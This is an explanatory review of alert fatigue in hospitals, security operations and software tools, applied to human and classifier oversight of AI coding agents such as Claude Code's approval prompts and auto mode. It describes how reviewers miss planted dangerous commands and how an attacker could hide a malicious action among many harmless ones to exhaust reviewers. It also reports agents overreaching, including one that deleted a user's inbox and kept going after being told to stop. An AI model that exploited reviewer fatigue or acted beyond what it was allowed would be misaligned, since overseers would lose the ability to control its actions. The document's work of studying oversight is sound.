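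For *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and their colleagues filmed nurses responding to bedside monitors at a children's hospital. The 551 hours of video covered 38 nurses and 100 children, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 (about 0.4%) required action. The median response time was 10.4 minutes, but HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter, and the delays put none of the children in danger.

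That is strong evidence against the idea that false alarms make people ignore all alarms equally. But the nurses could be selective because they knew the children and could tell one kind of alarm from another. A reviewer whose alerts are all labelled "suspicious activity" cannot be selective in the same way. Tiredness also slowed the nurses. Their response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours.

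### Separating overload from desensitisation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined which explanation fits. The study analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York health centres from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

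If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share of the alerts they receive. If desensitisation was the cause, clinicians' acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then decline. The researchers could not judge over a million alerts by hand, so they treated an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year.

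Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit, but their number of patients or visits made no difference. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any of them. At that rate, three more reminders per visit would reduce acceptance by about two-thirds. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% reduction in acceptance. Clinicians accepted under 1% of drug alerts, so any similar pattern there would have been hard to see.

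The test of desensitisation was much smaller, with only six new reminders that had enough data. Only one of them, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall. The researchers thought this was probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on.

Ancker and colleagues read these results as support for overload. The results support a version of it in which the number of alerts at one time matters more than how busy the person is. The effect of repeats fits distrust or matching just as well, since clinicians learn that a repeated alert is seldom informative. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted reminders more often, which counts against overload, although the researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this.

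The comparison is also between clinicians, and cause and effect could run in both directions. If a clinician ignores a reminder, it may well appear again at the patient's next visit, which raises both the clinician's number of reminders and her share of repeats. She would then look overloaded partly because she had ignored alerts.

Other studies disagree about whether clinicians become desensitised to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found no lasting decline in acceptance of 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024. The patient's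 history made a far larger difference than the year, as clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 96% when the patient hadn't.

Overall exposure to alerts may matter more than exposure to any one alert. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) found that doctors' responses to an alert about patients who had screened positive for depression were strongly associated with the total number of alerts the doctors had received over the past quarter. General distrust of alerts or a habit of dismissing them could explain an effect that builds up over three months, but a single crowded appointment can't.

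*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some failed to notice alerts, some recognised them by their titles or layout and dismissed them without reading further, and some found them exhausting to interpret. One compared clearing them to "whack-a-mole". Many of those who dismissed alerts at a glance did not feel fatigued by them, so a manager who asks reviewers whether they feel overwhelmed could miss the ones who have stopped reading the alerts. Some doctors had become more careful after a mistake or a change of role, but they tended to return to their old habits.

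Alert fatigue can also lead organizations to turn alerts off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors reported mainly negative effects. Some hospitals disabled alarms because nurses had been unable to cope with them in the past.

### Why security analysts stop believing alarms

Security analysts are a closer match for the people who review alerts from an agent monitor. Reading alerts is their job, real attacks are rare, and attackers try to look like ordinary users.

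In 2013, criminals broke into the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new $1.6 million tool detected their malware, and an operations centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's security staff had also disabled a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) opens with this case and suggests that staff may have doubted the alarm because they were used to false ones.

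"99% False Positives: A Qualitative Study of SOC Analysts' Perspectives on Security Alarms" reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven operations centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. The interviews showed that most of these alarms were what another analyst called "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects the pattern it was built to find but the activity is harmless. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

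This distinction may explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that staff at such centres did not consider false positives a serious problem. The staff may not have counted benign triggers as errors. Agents will produce plenty of benign triggers. An agent that reads a file of passwords because its task requires them will look just like one that is stealing them. A monitor needs information about the task to tell the two apart, and getting better at recognising password files won't help.

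The analysts' accounts fit the distrust explanation better than plain overload, but their distrust was selective. They had little trust in commercial tools that gave no reason for an alarm, but trusted alarms they had designed themselves for the network they were watching more. Analysts who worked for outside customers sometimes escalated even doubtful alarms because they feared looking incompetent or incurring a fine. Most of the centres were in Europe and in the security industry, and the analysts were describing their own behaviour, so the study is better evidence of why people lose trust than of how often they miss an attack.

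In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a genuine security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their decisions correctly. If reviewers in the worked example were right about 83% of both real and false alerts, they would recognise 7 or 8 of the 9 real ones and mistake 34 of the 200 false ones for real. Including the session that the monitor missed, two or three of the 10 dangerous sessions would get through each day, even without fatigue.

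*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* uses the share of alerts on which analysts record no decision as one measure of fatigue. This measure would miss nominal use, because an analyst who dismissed every alert without reading it would have no alerts without a decision.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built the overload explanation into a simulation of approval prompts for coding agents. A guard, which is a program that scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, allows low-scoring actions and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when she sees one. It depends on her load, the number of actions she has reviewed so far:

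reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

The reviewer makes no mistakes until her load exceeds her capacity. Each review beyond that lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her reliability is 50% at the 50th review and reaches 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 actions and varied how many the guard escalated. Dangerous actions run without review if the guard escalates too few, but the reviewer becomes too tired to stop them if it escalates too many. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best escalation rate was 64%, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When the guard escalated everything, 57% got through, because the reviewer judged roughly the last 60 actions at her minimum reliability and missed four-fifths of the dangerous ones among them. When her capacity was doubled to 50, the best escalation rate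 rose to 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through at that rate, compared with 39% when the guard escalated everything.

No human reviewer took part. Turan says the pattern, in which more oversight eventually makes things less safe, follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and the simulation cannot show that they do. The exact percentages could also easily change with different actions or labels. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions, chose many of them because they were hard to judge, and counted 83 of them as dangerous, a base rate of 66%. When three AI-simulated reviewers labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately about which were risky.

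The model also simplifies fatigue. It leaves out distrust and matching, because a useful alert tires the reviewer as much as a useless one, and it doesn't let her recover by taking a break. In the model she also makes no mistakes at first, unlike the analysts Moosmann and colleagues tested.

Even so, the model includes an effect that precision doesn't measure, which is that each unnecessary review uses attention the reviewer may need for a later, dangerous action. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed fresh until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With 250, however, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard.

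Turan's formula can also show when a less sensitive monitor is worth having. Suppose one reviewer with a capacity of 25 starts each day fresh and receives all 209 alerts from the worked example in random order. On average, she would recognise about 3.3 of the 9 real ones. If the monitor's false positive rate were 0.1%, she would receive only 29 alerts and recognise nearly all 9.

The developer might have to give up some recall for that lower rate. If recall fell from 90% to 60%, the monitor would flag only 6 of the 10 dangerous sessions, but the reviewer would recognise almost all 6, nearly twice as many as with the more sensitive monitor. This advantage depends on how soon the reviewer tires. With a capacity of about 100 alerts a day, she would do equally well with either monitor, and with a higher capacity she would do better with the more sensitive one. Turan knew of no study measuring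 how reliability declines in people who review agents' actions, and proposed one as the next step.

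## What happened to approval prompts for coding agents

Turan's simulation assumes that people become less reliable as they review more of an agent's actions. Anthropic has published measurements from real users of Claude Code, which make the tool's approval prompts the best-documented case of engineers who stopped using oversight they had been given. Most of these users don't work at companies that develop AI, but they face the same prompts and do the same kind of work as engineers who do.

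### From prompts to standing permissions

When Claude Code asks for approval, the user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask about that kind of action again. Users can also change their settings to let certain commands run without a prompt, or start a session with all prompts off. For a larger task, Claude may first present a plan for the user to accept or reject.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

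A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would approve 99.9% of all commands. The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% is more suspicious. As users exempt routine commands from prompts, the remaining prompts should concern less routine ones, and careful reviewers should refuse more of them. Better models that propose fewer bad commands could explain part of the fall, as could a change in who uses the product.

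The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently read some of what the agent asks them to approve. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most single commands give them much less to disagree with. The gap suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they approve.

Many users had also set up their tools to skip prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had given standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had written rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. Under 2% had only narrow permissions, such as one for running tests. The share with a standing permission was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive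 sessions started with prompts off.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about giving permissions to coding agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this cancelled out the time the agent saved. Another had worried about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" because the requests were so alike. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 33.6% figure is too low because people were reporting their own carelessness.

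### The planted commands

To find out how many dangerous commands people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

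The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The company also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
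| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A second reviewer would have been most useful for catching commands that the classifier missed, but the testers caught only 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue would cause such a decline, but it can't be the main reason they did badly, because they missed about 83% even at the start. At that point they were already less reliable than Turan's simulated reviewer at its most tired. Some of the decline may come from differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it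 didn't, people who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had seen 50 prompts.

The staged environment probably made the testers less careful than engineers at work. They had no code or data of their own to lose, and their job was to get through the session. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and the commands were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

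Each tester saw only one planted command. The average is precise because there were more than 1,000 testers, but the experiment can't show whether a minority of people are reliably careful. A developer would want to know that before choosing its reviewers.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without interruption. It reported the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The company had already decided what the classifier should block, so the 89% may partly reflect a choice of commands that suited the classifier. This concern applies less to the testers' 13.6%, since a clearly dangerous command should be easy for a person to recognize too.

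People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people with no professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who approved or refused each action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions and spent an average of 142 seconds in total on their decisions.

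They had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The requests were few and in plain language, more than a third were improper, and judging them was the whole task. Some participants may also have refused the lounge pass because they didn't want one, not because they spotted a danger. Even so, the result suggests that the low figure for Claude Code has a lot to do with the stream of technical, nearly always harmless requests, and isn't a fixed limit on human reviewers.

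### Lost vigilance or better supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, suggests a more favourable explanation for why people stop using prompts. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

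Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving every step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but even experienced users don't interrupt the agent in about 91% of turns.

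The rise in interruptions has other possible causes, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. New users with approval prompts on can redirect the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have worked differently from the start.

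Anthropic employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something harmful. Danger should be a common reason if experienced users had found a better way to catch dangerous actions.

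Wu, Wermke and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). When asked why they intervened, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This doesn't prove that developers care less about dangerous commands, which are much rarer than misunderstandings. But a rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better protection, because developers also interrupt agents to correct misunderstandings.

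Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who let agents work more freely made up for it in other ways, such as restricting what the agent can reach. They compared how much freedom developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. More freedom went with less scrutiny in 48 of the 77 combinations. None of the 110 comparisons between freedom and safeguards showed a reliable link.

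Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An engineer may feel safe clicking through prompts because she will read the code later, but the code may not show that the agent deleted data or exposed a password.

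Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who work on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These are correlations in volunteers' self-reports. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the first result held when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

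A survey by Salerno and colleagues gives some support to the idea that people have changed how they oversee agents. In it, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. But 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. Either of the first two figures plus the third exceeds 100%, so at least some people do both, perhaps depending on the task. Deadlines also matter. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything.

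Interrupting also works only if the user has time to do it. A user who sees an agent misread her instructions can stop it before it wastes an hour, but a destructive command may finish before she has read it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it studied among customers who build their own agents were irreversible. Watching and interrupting may be enough for nearly all the others, but only a check before the action can prevent an irreversible one.

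Experienced users have probably come to supervise the work more actively but check less carefully for dangerous actions. This decline in care may be smaller than it looks, because the tester experiment suggests that even fresh reviewers caught few dangerous commands when prompted for approval.

### Replacing the human reviewer

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which the classifier handles most approvals, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had chosen another default could keep it, and auto mode remained optional for large companies at first.

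Anthropic said in March that read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check. The classifier judges the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

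Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, for example by deleting something it had no permission to delete:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff, which helps explain why people might leave auto mode on. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 250 ordinary actions a day would be wrongly blocked about once a day. The agent then usually tries another approach, so the user may never have to deal with the mistake.

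The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every attempt did more harm than good.

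In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and focused on this weakness. They wrote 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but left open which things the agent could touch or how much damage was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous and more than half of the 253 actions they led to were unauthorised. The results show that the classifier's error rate depends heavily on how clearly people write their instructions. Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on the same actions, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

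Evidence from real use is more encouraging but less controlled. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or in how careful they were. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm was overall.

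In March Anthropic called the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. It also said that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review such changes themselves. The tester experiment suggests that few people check carefully all day, but some can do it for a while. Anthropic reports that an engineer at one of its customers, the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. An engineer who chooses to review a short, risky piece of work knows why she is reviewing it, which makes her more like Yan's participants than like a tester clicking through a long session.

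Filtering out routine requests may not be enough to make people more careful about the rest. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked the overreaching actions 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than those who judged all 18 actions. The task was too short to tire anyone, so a filter could still help over a full working day.

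### Whether overseers lose their skill

A classifier that handles nearly every decision may leave people less able to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which argues that the more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the system fails.

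An engineer supervising an agent would write less code and investigate fewer problems herself, so she would get less practice at weighing evidence and noticing when something is off. She would then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. When a rare failure came, she would no longer know the system well enough to recognise it. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success in training, models could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

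Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The evidence closest to coding agents comes from interviews with experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, since an agent may depart from a plan its user has read carefully. But the interviews don't show that developers lost skill over time, because they may always have taken these shortcuts.

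Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that evaluating search results is different from being asked to authorise an agent's actions in the middle of a plan.

Another reply, which the Claude Code data support, is that approval prompts did little to preserve anyone's skill. Every tester in Anthropic's experiment was in the loop, yet they missed most of the dangerous commands. Clicking "approve" is poor training in judging danger, because approving is almost always right and reviewers seldom learn when they were wrong. Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, as they also criticise repetitive prompts and want developers to design better ones. Their argument is a weak reason to bring back the old prompts, but still a reason to worry about what happens to people after the prompts are gone.

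The data don't show whether that worry is justified. The testers' decline happened within a single session, and a night's rest might have reversed it. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of engagement, but most of their interruptions concern the task, so they provide little evidence of whether those users could still recognise a dangerous command. To measure a loss of skill, a developer would have to test the same people with planted commands over many months, with some using auto mode and others approving actions by hand.

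Auto mode still depends on human skill when the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, because Claude Code then goes back to asking the user for approval. By then she may not have looked at a command for hours, and the requests come from an agent that has repeatedly tried to do things the classifier flagged as dangerous.

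## Why software developers drop security tools

In 2014 developers found a flaw in the X server, part of a widely used system for displaying windows on a screen. The flaw had been in the code since 1991, and an ordinary user could exploit it with a malformed font file to take full control of some computers. The developers found it with cppcheck, a free static analysis tool, which checks code for flaws without running it. Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (2015) that several tools could have found the flaw years earlier, but it seems nobody had used them on that code.

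Static analysis is the closest well-studied parallel to AI oversight. Its users are software engineers, and it produces many warnings, few of which concern serious faults. Researchers have asked developers what puts them off these tools, and public code repositories record when some projects removed a related tool. All of this evidence comes from tools that check code rather than AI systems.

### Warnings that are hard to act on

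For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, including 16 professionals at a large company and four graduate students who had worked in industry. Most also ran a tool during the interview and explained what they were doing.

All 20 developers thought static analysis was worthwhile. But 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to customise, 15 that they interrupted work, 14 that the output was poor, for example because of false positives or too many warnings, and 9 that the tools supported teamwork poorly. The sample is too small to rank these complaints reliably, but false alarms were clearly only one of several problems.

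The paper retells one participant's experience through a developer called Susie. She installs FindBugs and likes it at first, but later struggles to find and interpret its warnings, so she goes back to inspecting her code by hand. This takes more work, but she prefers it to the confusion. Other participants described smaller obstacles. One said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." Another avoided switching warnings off because he might forget to switch them on again.

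Smith, Nguyen Quang Do and Murphy-Hill (2020) studied the interfaces of four security tools in *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities*. Two of the researchers spent about a working day on each tool and recorded 194 usability problems. Of these, 96 involved missing or hard-to-find information, such as how serious a flaw was or how to fix it. One tool offered automatic fixes for only 3 of the 21 kinds of flaw in the test code.

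Smith and colleagues had twelve developers try two tools each, for about 20 minutes per tool. Nearly all of them had difficulty because the tools gave too little information about fixes. Smith and colleagues write that struggles like these lead developers to abandon tools, but they assumed this from the start, and sessions of under an hour couldn't test it. Their study is better evidence that a correct warning can be little more useful than a false alarm when a developer believes the flaw is real but can't work out how to fix it.

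Changing a tool's settings can remove some of this friction, but many users never change them. In *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools Straight Out of the Box?*, Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) surveyed people recruited almost entirely through a paid research service. They included invented tools in a list to screen out people who exaggerated their experience, and excluded the 260 respondents who claimed to have used one. Of the remaining 1,003, only 204 used static analysis for security. Of the 164 users who answered the questions about settings, 89 (54%) had never configured their tools.

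Only 6 of the 32 users with less than a year's experience had configured a tool, compared with 57 of the 106 with one to five years. People may learn to configure their tools over time, or those who never do may stop using them, which would raise the share of experienced users who have configured one. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate the two explanations. The default settings may also suit some people well.

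### False alarms and missed flaws

Researchers have often advised toolmakers to keep false positives below about 20% of warnings. But when Ami, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners for *False negative* (2023), in fields from car sensors to healthcare, nearly all said they would accept more false positives if the tool missed fewer flaws. The engineer who worked on car sensors, where a bug can kill people or cost millions, would not mind ten false positives if they prevented one missed flaw.

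Bennett and colleagues also found that users who configured their tools mostly wanted to find more vulnerabilities. Of 75 such users, 50 ranked this as their main reason, and only 7 ranked reducing the number of warnings first. They had switched extra rules on in 81% of the tools they configured and switched rules off in 56%.

Some of the people Ami and colleagues interviewed had rejected a tool over its false alarms. One, who worked on a Java web server, had stopped relying on such tools because they reported "all false positives and no genuine issues at all". Technical standards require the server to handle unusual web requests, and the tools wrongly reported this handling as a security flaw. The developer would have read through 100 false positives if there had been genuine flaws among them. Another interviewee called a tool a waste of time when 20% of its warnings were real. A third was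 using a tool with about the same precision but was disappointed that it seldom found anything serious.

A simple calculation can explain why people disagree about the same precision. Suppose it takes t minutes to read a warning, and a real finding saves V minutes of later trouble. Reading the warnings is worthwhile if

precision > t / V

If each warning takes five minutes to read and each real finding saves a full day's work (about 500 minutes), the warnings are worth reading even if only 1% of them are real. If a finding saves ten minutes, half the warnings must be real. Axelsson's limit for intrusion alarms, about one false alarm for every real one, would therefore suit findings that save only twice the time it takes to read a warning. A real finding is worth far more than that to the maker of car sensors.

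False alarms lead developers to drop tools even if missed flaws worry them more. One likely reason is that developers encounter false alarms all the time but seldom learn what a tool has missed. Bennett and colleagues cite a test of seven tools in which the best detected only 13% of real vulnerabilities in Java code. Yet the people Ami and colleagues interviewed generally believed that tools find the kinds of flaw they are designed to find, and one based this belief on user ratings. Only one interviewee had tested several tools before choosing.

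What people say they will tolerate also differs from how they behave after months of warnings. One interviewee said that developers dismiss a new warning because it resembles an old one. The car-sensor engineer described a vulnerability that cost the company millions. The company's tools could have detected it, but management had decided not to run them on what looked like a minor fix.

### The influence of colleagues and managers

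Witschey and colleagues classify security tools as preventive innovations, which are hard to spread because their benefits are hard to see. They surveyed developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists to find out what predicts tool use. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about their work on a five-point scale.

The strongest predictor of using a security tool was agreement with the statement "I have seen what others do using security tools." Each additional point of agreement multiplied the odds of use by 4.46. The multiplier was 4.37 for having superiors who expect developers to use security tools, 3.16 for believing that users of these tools have more prestige, and 1.49 for working on software where security is very important. If a developer has a 30% chance of using a tool, multiplying the odds by 4.46 raises that chance to 66%, while multiplying them by 1.49 raises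 it to 39%.

Engineers can see a tool's benefit by watching a colleague use it. An engineer whose own checks have found nothing all year may keep running them if she has seen the same tool catch someone else's mistake. She may also learn how to read its warnings, which was the most common difficulty in the interviews by Johnson and colleagues.

But the causation can also be reversed, since people who use a tool have more reason to notice others using it. The sampling may also have exaggerated the link. In the first round, 130 of 194 respondents never used security tools, so the researchers recruited a second group through mailing lists for security tool users. Of those 61 people, 59 were users, and they had probably often seen others use the tools. Combining the groups would make exposure to other users look like a strong predictor even if it had little effect within either group.

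The survey also measured use too loosely to show who had stopped. The answer "never" covered both people who had abandoned a tool and people who had never tried one. A developer counted as a frequent user if a tool automatically analysed her code whenever she submitted it, whether or not she read the results. That could partly explain the strong effect of superiors' expectations, because it is easier for a manager to require the automatic check than to make anyone read its results.

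### What project records show

A project's files can show when its developers removed a tool, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. Dependabot, a bot on the code-hosting site GitHub, has left an especially large record. It watches the outside packages a project uses and proposes updates, some of which fix known vulnerabilities. It opened more than 75 million proposals in 2022, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025).

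*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that 206 of the 1,823 projects in its dataset, about 11%, had dropped Dependabot. Only 27 had stated why. Nine blamed too many notifications, five couldn't configure the bot as they wanted, and three said it used up too much of their allowance for automated testing. Others mentioned bugs or missing features.

Notification fatigue was the most common stated reason, but only a third of the projects that gave a reason cited it. The 179 projects that gave no reason may have had different ones, since annoyed people are probably more likely to explain themselves.

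Of the 206 projects that removed the bot, 141 kept automatic updates by switching to another bot or building their own process. The other 65, or 3.6% of the whole dataset, may have stopped without a replacement. A safety team that counted every removal as a loss of protection would have overstated the loss about threefold.

Some removals are temporary. Dependabot has a "cooldown" setting that makes it wait before proposing a newly released version. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) found three projects whose maintainers had removed the setting completely while trying to find out why the bot had stopped opening proposals. All three projects later restored it. In three other projects, maintainers removed the setting for one type of package because Dependabot did not support it there. Two of them restored it when Dependabot added support.

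The 11% also leaves out neglect, because a study of removals can't detect projects that keep Dependabot running but ignore its proposals.

### When finding outruns fixing

Developers can also tire of a tool because it finds more real problems than they can respond to. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses the company's models to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reports some of them to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source projects, and tracks them in a public ledger. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) in Infosecurity Magazine.

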